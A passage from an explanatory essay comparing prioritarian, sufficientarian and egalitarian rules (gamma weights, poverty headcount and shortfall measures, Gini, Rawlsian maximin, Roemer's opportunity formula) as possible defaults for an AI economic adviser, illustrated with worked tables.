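But an adviser shouldn't simply adopt a γ of 5. The same conversion gives about 2.3 for the choices people made about their own lives, where nobody else's claims were at stake. Part of the apparent concern for the worse off may therefore be caution, or a belief that moving from a 4 to a 6 is a bigger improvement than moving from a 6 to an 8. On the survey's highest estimate, participants would have given up 1.8 points of average life satisfaction for complete equality. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and a standard correction for this cuts that estimate to about 0.7. Egalitarians would have refused the same gambles as prioritarians, so the results are consistent with either view.

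Earlier research is less favourable. The review of surveys and experiments in Adler and Norheim's collection did not find broad public support for the Pigou–Dalton principle, which separates prioritarians from utilitarians. People may be more willing to refuse a gamble with a whole society than to approve of taking wellbeing from one person to give it to another.

### One person facing a risk

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that the rule leads to bad advice when a choice affects only one person. Suppose a worker can choose between two pensions. One gives her equal chances of a retirement with a well-being of 80 or 20, and the other guarantees 49. The first is better for her on average, by 50 to 49. But if an adviser weights the possible results with a γ of 0.5, the risky pension is worth (√80 + √20)/2, or 6.7, and the safe one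 is worth √49, or 7. The adviser would therefore recommend the safe pension, as it would for any guarantee above 45.

When a choice affects only one person, the usual reason for favouring the worse off, that their claims are stronger than other people's, doesn't apply. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the prioritarian rule fails to account for an important difference between trade-offs within one life and those between several, much the same mistake that Rawls accused utilitarians of making.

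*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) replies that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to people leading separate lives, and that the intuition about the single person isn't decisive. Prioritarians can also say that their view ranks outcomes and needn't be the only guide to action. An adviser could regard a retirement at 20 as especially bad and still help the worker get the pension that is better for her. That seems right for a chatbot answering her question, but it doesn't help a ministry choosing one pension scheme for millions of people, some of whom will certainly end up at 20.

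### Weighting before or after chance decides

The ministry's case also raises the question of whether to apply the weights to people's prospects or to the results. Suppose a risky scheme uses a coin toss to decide what two workers get. If the coin lands heads, the first ends up at 80 and the second at 20, and if it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. Under a safe scheme, both get 49. γ is again 0.5.

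If the adviser weights the results, the risky scheme scores √80 + √20, or about 13.4, however the coin lands, and the safe scheme, which gives both workers 49, scores 14. The adviser therefore recommends the safe scheme, although each worker's average under the risky one is 50 and both would be right to prefer it for themselves. If the adviser weights each worker's prospects instead, the risky scheme scores √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so the adviser recommends it despite knowing that, however the coin lands, the result will be worse than the safe scheme's by the adviser's own formula.

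The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that every prioritarian method must either reject the policy with better prospects for each person in some cases, or prefer a policy that is certain to turn out worse in others. Utilitarians avoid this problem because, when well-being is simply added up, what is better in prospect for each person never conflicts with what is certain to turn out better. This is a real advantage of utilitarianism and the main reason some philosophers reject the prioritarian view.

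A third method converts each possible result into the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels across the possible results. For the risky scheme, the level is 45 whichever way the coin lands, so the safe scheme is better. For the worker on her own, the levels are 80 and 20, which average 50, so she gets the risky pension. This matches most people's reactions to both cases, but it makes the advice depend on people whom the decision cannot affect, so in principle an adviser would have to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing a pension scheme.

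For taxes and budgets, weighting the results seems the best of the three. A ministry can usually predict how many people will do badly, even when it cannot name them, and having once had good prospects does not help those who end up at 20.

### An adviser with a γ

One objection to using this rule as a default is that γ is arbitrary. Parfit's appeal to judgement offers no way to choose between 0.5 and 2, and a developer who picks one has made a political decision for every user. But a developer who chooses the utilitarian sum has also picked a value, since that sets γ to 0. How much the exact value matters depends on the decision. In the table, every γ between 0.21 and 6.85 gives the same recommendation, but in Nagel's case, someone with a γ of 1 would move to a different place from someone with a γ of 2. As with η, an adviser can report the values of γ at which its recommendation changes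 for each decision, ideally expressed as how much of a transfer may leak away.

Perhaps no fixed γ is right. In normal times hospitals tend to treat the sickest first, but in a disaster they switch to the patients most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, develop some rules that become more utilitarian as society's overall welfare falls and others that become less so. The Atkinson formula can do neither, because halving everyone's wellbeing leaves its ranking unchanged. An economic adviser would have to decide whether a recession calls for a more utilitarian rule, as a disaster does in hospitals, or for protecting the poor first. Echenique and colleagues note that governments have responded to crises by moving education money towards vulnerable pupils.

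Giving extra weight to the worse off also magnifies errors in measuring their wellbeing. If group A's true score under Growth were 16 instead of 9, Growth would tie with Targeted at a γ of 0.5, but the same 7-point error in group D's score would leave Targeted ahead. Surveys and tax records often cover the poorest households badly, so a prioritarian adviser would rely most on its weakest data. Group averages are also not enough, because the formula's result depends on how wellbeing varies within each group.

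Automated systems may have to use cruder versions of the rule. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, illustrate it with an employment agency that offers support first to the jobseekers in greatest hardship. For simplicity, they assume that the same resources are equally valuable to everyone. Without that assumption, a prioritarian would also need to know how much each person would gain from the support, which a ranking by hardship alone ignores. Cooper and colleagues, who want AI systems to be more cautious with other people's lives, also say that no system relying on such wellbeing weights should operate without human supervision.

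Even with a precise γ, many small gains can still outweigh one large loss, as they can in the utilitarian sum. At a γ of 0.5, it takes 60 people rising from 99 to 100 to justify one person's fall from 36 to 9. At a γ of 2, it takes 826. If a user thinks that no number of comfortable people could justify that fall, no value of γ will represent their view.

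## The sufficientarian rule of a threshold for everyone

Sufficientarians care most that people reach the threshold of having enough. They can refuse to trade a loss below that threshold for gains above it, no matter how many gains there are.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave sufficientarianism its modern form in a 1987 article that attacked economic equality as a moral ideal. He argued that the moral aim is that "each should have enough", and that once everyone does, it makes no moral difference if some have more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. If the medicine were shared equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, but eight could live if the other two got none.

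Frankfurt was writing about money. On his definition, people have enough if they could reasonably be content with what they have, because a lack of money isn't the cause of whatever is wrong in their lives. That threshold could be well above an official poverty line.

Paula Casal, a critic of sufficientarianism, split it into two claims in 2007. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that, once they do, equality and priority for the worse off no longer matter. Many people accept the positive thesis but reject the negative one. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, offers them a weaker version, in which our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough but don't disappear. Timmer (2021) includes this version by defining sufficientarianism as the positive thesis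 combined with either the negative thesis or Shields's claim that our reasons change.

Roger Crisp, another philosopher, had argued for the negative thesis in 2003. In his example, ten rich people have a wellbeing of 80 and 10,000 super-rich people have a wellbeing of 90, and fine wine could raise everyone in one of the groups by two points. A prioritarian would give each rich person's gain slightly more weight than each super-rich person's, but Crisp saw no reason to. He thought that priority for the worse off comes from compassion, and that an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion for people whose lives were good enough. In his version, non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Benefits to people below the threshold matter more the worse off they are, and among people above it an adviser could simply add up wellbeing.

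### Counting people or measuring the gap

None of this tells an adviser what to do when some people will fall short whatever happens. In the table of five options, where 40 counts as enough, every option leaves at least one group below the line. The adviser could maximise the number of people who reach the threshold, z, or minimise the total amount by which people miss it:

Headcount = the number of people with wᵢ ≥ z

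Shortfall = the sum of (z − wᵢ) over everyone below z

With one person from each group, the results are:

| Option | People at 40 or above | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2 | 35 | 977 |
| Targeted | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Threshold | 3 | 24 | 576 |
| Worst-off first | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal | 0 | 60 | 900 |

An adviser using the headcount rule would recommend Threshold, although it leaves group A on 16, while an adviser using the shortfall rule would recommend Worst-off first, although only one group reaches 40. They would disagree even if they had the same instruction to "ensure a minimum", the same threshold and the same forecasts, so the instruction is incomplete until someone specifies how to count failures.

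Economists who measure poverty faced the same choice. Erik Thorbecke needed a way to measure food poverty in Kenya in the late 1970s, and the work led to a family of measures that he published with James Foster and Joel Greer in 1984. Applied to wellbeing, their formula is:

P_α = (1/n) × the sum of ((z − wᵢ)/z)^α over everyone below z

If α is 0, each person below the line counts as 1, so the formula gives the share of people who are poor. If α is 1, it gives the total shortfall divided by nz, and if α is 2, it squares each person's gap before adding. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) explain in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that someone with twice the gap counts 2^α times as much, and that at very high values of α only the poorest person matters. In the table, an adviser who minimises P_α picks Threshold if α is below about 0.35 and Worst-off first if it is higher.

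In 1976, Amartya Sen proposed two tests for a poverty measure. It should rise when a poor person gets poorer, and when a poor person gives money to someone less poor. The headcount fails both. Suppose the threshold is 40 and two people are at 10 and 30. If the poorer person gives 5 points to the other, the headcount and the total shortfall stay the same, but the sum of squared shortfalls rises from 1,000 to 1,250. If the poorer person gives 10 instead, the other reaches the threshold and the headcount falls from two to one.

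The table contains an example of this objection about tiny gains across the line. Moving from Targeted to Threshold takes 20 points from group A, which was already below 40, while group B gains 13 and crosses the line. Benbaji (2005), in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, defends sufficientarianism but calls the pure headcount version "obviously unacceptable", since it gives no reason to care how badly off people are if they can't reach the line. Frankfurt's medicine example makes counting heads look better than it is, because four units of the medicine are worth no more than none, which is seldom true of income or wellbeing.

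*Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023) nevertheless gives a formal argument for the headcount. Its main axiom concerns a society where everyone starts with the same goods. If a change in Alice's share makes that society worse, no change to anyone else's share can make up for any of the loss. This sounds like strict priority for the worst off, but Chambers and Ye prove that when people are interchangeable and each person's share is assessed independently of the others, the axiom allows only two grades of life, enough and not enough. With a third grade, lifting Bob from the middle to the top would be an improvement whatever had happened to Alice, which the axiom forbids. Anyone who thinks that 36 is better than 16 when the threshold is 40 therefore has to give up one of these assumptions, and the axiom about Alice seems the obvious one to drop.

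### Where the line comes from

The best-known official threshold is the World Bank's international poverty line of $3.00 per person per day. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that its staff took the national poverty lines of 23 countries classified as low-income when they set their lines, converted the lines into dollars adjusted for local prices, and found the median. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the staff rounded to the nearest ten cents. Poor countries typically set their own lines by adding the cost of the food that people there eat to an allowance for other needs, such as clothing and shelter.

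So the figure depends on people's needs, what governments regard as basic, and statistical convention. The Bank also publishes a line of $8.30 a day, which is typical of upper-middle-income countries. In 2022, about 838 million people lived below $3.00 and about 3.8 billion below $8.30. National lines vary even more, from as little as $1.50 to $30 or $40 in some of the richest countries, according to Our World in Data.

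A low line is still useful. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* argues that it helps to track the people in greatest need and focus scarce resources on them. The latest estimate is that 824 million people were living in extreme poverty in 2024 (World Bank, 2026). For policy within a country, however, the Bank recommends using the national line. If an AI adviser applied the $3.00 line in the Netherlands, hardly anyone would fall below it.

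Critics object that any such line is arbitrary. Philosophers have tied it to contentment, dignity, freedom from duress or the limits of compassion, but none of these gives a number that a ministry could use. Crisp suggested that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone, which would put most of the world below his threshold. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, find the literature "remarkably elusive" about how to choose the line and propose that a deliberative body should vote on it. They prove that with an odd number of voters, majority rule gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly if each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it. For example, if three voters want 36, 40 and 50, the result is 40, and the first voter can't lower it by pretending to want 10.

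Sufficientarians can rightly reply that every rule so far has needed a number from somewhere, but the headcount rule is unusually sensitive to its number. If the line in the table moves from 40 to 39, the rule switches from Threshold to Worst-off first, which then brings everyone up to the line. If it moves to 50, Growth and Targeted tie. The shortfall rule is steadier. It picks Worst-off first for any line from 37 to 44, Targeted from 46 to 90, and Growth above 91. When the line is higher than everyone's score, minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising total wellbeing, so a sufficientarian using this rule would choose the same policy as a utilitarian.

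### What groups chose in the laboratory

In the 1980s Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested which principle people would agree on if they didn't know where they would end up in the distribution. They put students into groups of five and taught them four principles for dividing income:

- maximise the lowest income
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average, provided that nobody falls below a floor
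- maximise the average, provided that the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit

After practising on their own, the students discussed the principles and tried to agree on one. The experimenters then chose a distribution that fitted the group's principle, assigned each member to an income class at random, and paid them real money based on that class. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

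Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports the choices of 81 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland. Of these, 63 chose the highest average income with a floor, ten chose the highest average alone and seven chose a limit on the income gap. Only one chose to maximise the lowest income, the rule Rawls expected people to choose if they didn't know their own position. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa compared Polish and American students in 1991 and also found that the floor was the most popular choice. In another version of the experiment, participants earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes, and the experimenters taxed and redistributed it under the chosen principle. Participants continued to support the floor after paying for it.

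The participants were mostly students playing for modest sums, and the list of options may have favored the winning principle. A floor with a high average was an obvious compromise between the first two principles, which may be why groups could agree on it. A 2003 study with a different design found more support for Rawls. Philip Michelbach and colleagues asked American students to judge income distributions for imaginary societies, and a considerable minority gave priority to the worst off, much as Rawls proposed.

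People who agree on a floor can still disagree about how high it should be. The groups had to name an amount as well as a principle, and in the table of five the amount determines which option the principle selects. Of the options that meet the floor, Growth has the highest average if the floor is 9 or less, and Targeted does if it is between 10 and 36. Only Worst-off first meets a floor between 37 and 39. No option meets a floor of 40, so the adviser must again choose between the headcount and the shortfall. The winning principle also isn't purely sufficientarian, since above the floor it maximises the average, as a utilitarian would if income were wellbeing.

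### How much a floor may cost

Most modern sufficientarians avoid the problem of tiny gains by trying to bring everyone as close to the threshold as possible. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, argues that their view is still too extreme because it gives this goal absolute priority, so that even the smallest gain below the threshold outweighs any loss above it.

For example, the shortfall rule ranks Worst-off first above Targeted. Moving from Targeted to Worst-off first gains groups A and B 3 points each, but group C falls from 64 to 39 and group D from 81 to 49. The rule counts only the last of C's 25 lost points and ignores D's loss entirely. Crisp considered a similar case, with a threshold of 25, and accepted that raising one person from 22 to 24 should take priority over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. In a national budget the problem would be permanent, because rare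 diseases and accidents will always leave somebody below the line, and absolute priority would direct all spare money to ever more difficult cases. Knight adds that the rule takes no account of whether people are responsible for their own position.

He suggests making the threshold important but not absolute. A simple way to do this is to give each point below 40 more weight than each point above it. If points below 40 count less than 1.33 times as much, the adviser recommends Growth. Between 1.33 and 11.2 it recommends Targeted, and above 11.2 it recommends Worst-off first. This weighting is also one way to formalize the kind of shift Shields has in mind. But Knight acknowledges that the weighted view needs more specification than prioritarianism. Someone has to choose both a threshold and a weight, whereas the usual prioritarian formula needs only γ.

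The rule gives too little guidance once everyone is above the threshold. If every score in the table were 40 points higher, everyone would have enough under all five options. The headcount and shortfall rules would then rank Growth, with scores from 49 to 140, level with Equal, where everyone would have 65. Frankfurt's view allows an adviser to break the tie by total wellbeing, which favours Growth. Casal and others object that this would overlook large inequalities, even when they came from racial discrimination or the luck of being born into a rich family. Some sufficientarians answer that people find it harder to be content when others have far more, so great inequality can push people below the threshold. This reply helps only if the effect is big enough, and it makes the threshold harder to measure.

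### A threshold as an AI default

One practical advantage of a threshold over η and γ is that many governments already publish one. An AI adviser that uses the national poverty line doesn't have to invent a number, and users can look up where it came from. But the line is set in money, so an adviser that relies on it can be wrong about who has enough.

A threshold is also easy to audit. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that anyone can check whether everyone has enough by looking at the actual outcome, whereas checking that a system has maximised something requires comparing the outcome with every feasible alternative. They add that when a system misses its goal, as real systems do, auditors should also check who falls short. If 5% of a population is below the line and nearly all of them belong to one ethnic group, there is an injustice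 that the 5% figure alone doesn't show.

The threshold has to apply to individuals rather than to group averages. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, turn sufficientarianism into a constraint on automated decisions. Under this constraint, each social group must reach a minimum level of expected benefit, and inequality above that level is acceptable. A group whose members are evenly split between 20 and 70 averages 45, so it would pass a threshold of 40 even though half its members are far below it.

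How the system counts failures matters most when the system itself searches for the best policy. Suppose an automated planner has 24 points of wellbeing to hand out. It could lift 24 people from 39 to 40, or one person from 16 to 40. A planner that maximises the headcount would help the 24, and one that minimises the total shortfall would rank the two options equally. A planner that minimises squared shortfalls would help the person on 16, because that reduces the total by 576, while helping the 24 reduces it by only 24. The squared version is also less sensitive to small errors in the data. If the three groups on 39 under Worst-off first were actually on 40, the option's headcount would jump from one to four, while its sum of squared shortfalls would only fall from 3 to 0.

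The squared shortfall below the national poverty line is a reasonable default measure for a programme meant to relieve poverty. It fits tax policy less well, because many tax decisions mainly move money between people above the line. An adviser choosing between two tax schedules could still report how each would affect people below the line, but would need another principle to compare the effects on everyone else.

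## Egalitarian rules of equal shares and of the worst-off first

Egalitarians, unlike sufficientarians, care about the gap between two people even when both have enough. Their reasons differ and lead to different advice. Some want everyone's outcomes to be equal, and some want the worst-off group to do as well as possible. Others ask whether people fell behind through bad luck, or whether the gap gives some people power over the rest.

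### Equal outcomes

The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of how unequal outcomes are. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, an analyst takes the average gap between two people picked at random and divides it by twice the average score. The five options give:

| Option | Average wellbeing | Average gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
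| Growth | 56.5 | 39.8 | 0.35 |
| Targeted | 54.3 | 20.4 | 0.19 |
| Threshold | 44.5 | 18.0 | 0.20 |
| Worst-off first | 41.5 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| Equal | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |

An adviser that only minimises the Gini coefficient recommends Equal, although every group would do better under Targeted. Even group A would be 11 points worse off under Equal.

Parfit's levelling-down objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that ruins the better-off and helps nobody must be in one way good. In his starkest case, someone makes the sighted blind without giving sight to anyone. Parfit did not object to redistribution as such. He was even inclined to support a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted newborn to a blind twin, because that helps the blind twin. Egalitarians can reply that blinding the sighted would be wrong overall, but this doesn't answer the objection, because their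 view still implies that it would be good in one way.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that there is something good in levelling down. He argues that the objection draws its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. He then looks for cases where the Slogan fails. Imagine two afterlives in which the saints do equally well, but in the second the sinners do better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet most people would find something bad about it. Or suppose that one generation has children now and uses up its resources, when it could have conserved the resources and had different children later. This policy seems worse than conserving, even though the children who inherit the depleted world can't complain that it made them worse off, because without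 it they would never have existed.

Temkin points out that justice, freedom and utility, like equality, have ugly results when pursued alone. He writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." For example, he thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he would not blind anyone to improve it.

*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan, arguing that the value of freedom, rights and virtue can be explained by how they affect people, but that the value of equality of outcome can't. Temkin's cases make the Slogan an unsafe premise but, as he admits, they don't establish that equality has value of its own. Someone might think that sinners deserve less than saints and still see nothing good in everyone being blind.

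Economic advisers can often leave this dispute open, because hardly any egalitarian cares only about equality. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, says that any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist, who weighs equality against other ideals. One simple way to do this is to start from average wellbeing and subtract a penalty for inequality:

Score = average wellbeing × (1 − λ × Gini coefficient)

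The weight λ (lambda) sets how much equality matters. When λ is 0, the formula ranks options by average wellbeing, as a utilitarian would for a fixed population. When λ is 1, it matches a formula that Amartya Sen proposed in 1976 for comparing national incomes. The adviser recommends Growth if λ is below 0.23, Targeted from 0.23 to 1.53, Worst-off first from 1.53 to 8.8, and Equal above 8.8.

Parfit's comparison of two societies can be used to find someone's λ, though he didn't use this formula. In one society everyone is at 150, and in the other half the people are at 200 and half are at a lower level, N. If N is 199, nearly every pluralist prefers the unequal society, and if N is 101, most prefer the equal one. He thought the choice might be hard when N is between about 120 and 150. Someone who is indifferent at 120 has a λ of 0.5, and someone who is indifferent at 150 has a λ of 2. The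 second person sees no improvement when half the population rises from 150 to 200 and nobody loses anything. In a large population, any λ above 1 has a similar effect, because a gain for the richest person alone then lowers the formula's result. An adviser can avoid recommending levelling down by keeping λ at 1 or below, which leaves Growth and Targeted as the possible recommendations.

Egalitarians must also choose how to measure inequality. Threshold has a smaller average gap than Targeted but a higher Gini coefficient, because its overall average is lower. Temkin thinks a gap between 1,000 and 2,000 is a worse inequality than one between 10 and 20, but both have the same Gini coefficient.

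Some people, whom Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, favour equal shares without thinking that inequality is bad in itself. They object to unfair treatment, so they would complain if an official handed out public money unequally for no good reason, but might not if the wind scattered it unequally. They escape the levelling-down objection because they needn't welcome a disaster that makes people equal. Their view is a sensible starting point for an AI adviser dividing something to which nobody has a special claim, such as a dividend from state-owned oil. The AI would recommend equal shares until someone gave a reason for unequal ones. Earned income is a harder case, because many people think they have a claim to what they earn.

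Equality of outcome needs no information about people's choices, which makes it easy to automate. But because it ignores those choices, it would require continuous transfers to people who squander what they receive, as Kuppler and colleagues note. A system can also satisfy an equality rule while leaving society as unequal as before. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) count only the benefit or harm that people get from the decision itself, not how well off they already were. By that measure, giving a cleaner and a banker the same payment is equal. An AI adviser should report the Gini coefficient and what it covers, but shouldn't try to minimise it.

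### The worst-off group first

John Rawls proposed that a fair society follows rules people would choose without knowing their own place in it. In his original position, representatives of the citizens choose from behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, religion or aims. They must agree unanimously on one theory from a list that includes utilitarianism, and they can't renegotiate.

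Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose principles of justice in a strict order. Equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, come first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle third. The difference principle allows inequalities in income, wealth and power only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. For example, it permits higher pay for surgeons if that brings the poorest better care than any more equal arrangement would.

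One of Rawls's arguments uses maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst result is best. He agreed that this is usually a bad way to handle risk, but thought it made sense when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face results they couldn't accept under the other options. A person who might lose freedom of religion under utilitarianism has reason to be this cautious.

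The argument is much weaker for the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin isn't rational even in the original position if the alternative also guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum, and then maximises the average. That alternative resembles the floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. Rawls insisted in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that his principle of distribution and the maximin rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. Much of his case rests on reciprocity. He thought the worst-off couldn't willingly support a society that made them poorer so that better-off people could gain, whereas under his principles nobody gains at their expense.

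Of the five options, Worst-off first does best under maximin because its lowest score is 39, compared with 36 for Targeted. But the table only roughly represents Rawls's theory. It shows wellbeing, while he was concerned with primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which people need whatever their aims. It also doesn't show whether a policy respects the liberties and opportunities that take precedence in his theory. If Worst-off first worked by assigning people to jobs, Rawls would reject it regardless of its scores. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) also meant his principles to apply to the "basic structure of society", which includes the constitution, property law and the economic system, rather than to every budget decision.

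John Harsanyi, whose own version of the veil leads to the highest average wellbeing, argued that maximin often leads to absurd decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so under maximin the person should stay, however small the risk. In his next case, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off.

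The general objection to maximin is that it allows no trade-off between gains to the worst off and losses to better-off groups. It ranks Worst-off first above Targeted because groups A and B gain 3 points each, and it would do so even if group D lost 1,000 points, provided that D stayed above 39. A prioritarian with a high γ would eventually switch to Targeted as D's loss grew.

Rawls replied that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", so it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A country can face the pneumonia case on a large scale when it decides whether to direct scarce medical staff towards the patients who would benefit most or towards the most hopelessly ill. Harsanyi also asked what number of people could mark the point where one morality replaces another.

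Rawls has a better answer than Harsanyi allows. The basic structure differs from a doctor's decision because it shapes people's whole lives and they can't opt out of it, not mainly because it affects more people. But this answer also limits where the difference principle applies. Dividing a hospital budget affects hundreds of thousands of people without redesigning the basic structure, so an AI adviser that applied maximin to it would not be following Rawls. The two also disagree about more than how to handle probabilities. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's total welfare.

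They were closer on taxes than their argument suggests, since Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation for studying income tax. Suppose a study based on maximin finds that the best top tax rate is 50%. Maximin gives no weight to what the rich lose, so the best rate under it is the point past which a further rise would no longer help the poorest. A utilitarian gives that loss some weight, so for them 50% is a ceiling and the best rate is probably a little lower. An AI adviser could likewise report the maximin rate as an upper limit.

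Maximin requires less information than the rules that add up wellbeing, because the adviser compares only people's levels, not their gains and losses. Replacing every score in the table with its square root would not change the recommendation, so the adviser needs no γ and no agreed zero point. The adviser also does not need to know why anyone is badly off.

However, the recommendation depends entirely on the lowest scores. If group A's score under Worst-off first were 35 instead of 39, Targeted would win. Applying the rule to individuals makes this worse. If one person with an untreatable illness would be at 5 whatever the government did, all five options would tie. Leximin, a refinement of the rule, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on, but it still lets a tiny gain near the bottom outweigh any loss further up. That is too extreme for an AI adviser's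 default on everyday budgets. For large reforms to the tax and benefit system, the adviser should at least show which option is best for the worst-off group.

### Bad luck and bad choices

Many people who object to inequality don't mind it when it results from people's own decisions. Temkin describes objectionable inequality as some people being worse off than others "through no fault or choice of their own". Luck egalitarians build their theory on this distinction. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) explain in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that luck egalitarians want people's outcomes to depend on responsible choices and not on "brute luck", such as having rich parents or being struck by lightning.

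Suppose that a government is redesigning its support for unemployed people. Half of them grew up in a poor district with weak schools, and half in a rich one. Within each district, half the people put more effort into training than the other half. In the poor district, the two halves train for 4 and 12 hours a week, and in the rich district for 14 and 20. The government has three plans with the same budget:

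- Flat pays everyone the same benefit.
- Conditional cuts the benefit of anyone who trains for less than 12 hours a week and pays the others more.
- Compensating lowers the benefit slightly to fund tutors and childcare in the poor district.

The table shows each person's expected weekly income, including any earnings.

| Plan | Poor district, less effort | Poor district, more effort | Rich district, less effort | Rich district, more effort |
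|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | £180 | £220 | £220 | £340 |
| Conditional | £120 | £260 | £240 | £380 |
| Compensating | £160 | £300 | £200 | £320 |

The weakest idea of equal opportunity requires only that everyone compete under the same relevant rules. Conditional meets this standard because its 12-hour rule applies to everyone. Arif Khan and colleagues show what the standard leaves out, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In his example, any child can compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. They add that losing one contest makes it harder to win the next. For example, someone whose benefit falls to £120 may not be able to pay for the bus to a training course.

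Rawls's fair equality of opportunity goes further, requiring that people with the same talent and motivation have the same prospects whatever family they were born into. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that an automated system choosing between adult applicants acts too late to provide this. Researchers have therefore often taken it to require equal success rates across social groups, assuming that talent and motivation are evenly spread among them. An adviser on budgets can act earlier, by recommending money for the poor district's schools.

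A luck egalitarian must decide how much of the difference in training hours is due to choice. If all of it is, the people who get £120 under Conditional are bearing the consequence of choosing to train for only 4 hours. But weak schools and a lack of childcare also affect how much people train. If hours were the only measure of effort, the less hard-working half of the rich district would count as trying harder than the more hard-working half of the poor one.

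The economist John Roemer offered a solution in the 1990s. His method sorts people into types, according to circumstances they can't control, and measures effort by how someone ranks within their type. Someone who trains more than most people from the poor district then counts as making the same effort as someone who trains more than most people from the rich district. For each effort rank, the adviser finds the type that does worst, and then averages those results across the ranks:

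Score = the average, over all effort ranks π, of the lowest v(t, π) among the types t

Here v(t, π) is the outcome for someone of type t at rank π. Under Flat, the lower result is £180 for less effort and £220 for more, which gives a score of 200. Conditional scores 190, from £120 and £260. Compensating scores highest at 230, from £160 and £300, so it is the best policy by Roemer's formula. The formula allows people who make less effort to get less, but works against differences between people who make the same effort in different circumstances.

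The result depends on which circumstances count. If the adviser puts everyone in a single type, the formula compares only average incomes and selects Conditional, at £250. If it decides that effort is also a product of upbringing and treats each of the four groups as a separate type, the formula becomes maximin and selects Flat. Roemer left the list of circumstances to each society. Temkin warns that a full account of which inequalities are unfair might require solving the problem of free will, and an AI adviser that chooses the list itself is taking a position on that problem.

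Luck egalitarianism also requires far more information about people's lives than the other rules. To apply it to individuals, a benefits agency would need to know why someone left a job, whether they could have moved for work, and what their childhood was like. Tax records don't contain this, and applicants have good reason to slant their answers in their own favor. Roemer's formula requires less information for designing policy, because surveys can supply the averages for each type. It is therefore useful to a ministry as a second check, but a poor default for a chatbot that has only what one user has typed, or for a system that decides individual claims.

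### Living as equals

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that luck egalitarians had misunderstood the point of equality, which was to end oppression and let people live together as equals. She thought their view was too harsh to people who make bad choices, since it could leave an uninsured driver who caused an accident to die at the roadside. She also thought it insulted the people it helped, and imagined a State Equality Board sending cheques with letters telling recipients they were being compensated for being untalented or ugly.

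Anderson's alternative is a form of relational egalitarianism, which judges a society by how its members relate to each other. Kuppler and colleagues summarise it as requiring that everyone have enough resources to take part in society as an equal, free from coercion and domination. Inequalities above that level are acceptable if they don't undermine anyone's standing as an equal.

In the benefits example, suppose a person needs £170 a week to pay for housing, travel and a phone. Flat is then the only plan that lets everyone take part, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that their failure wasn't their fault. Anderson accepted that a society could expect people to work if they are able to, so she wouldn't necessarily reject every condition. But she would ask who had the power to cut a payment and whether the claimant could challenge it. Luck egalitarians can reply that they also value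 compassion and could add a floor to their own rule. If the government raised the lowest income under Compensating to £170, the two sides would disagree much less.

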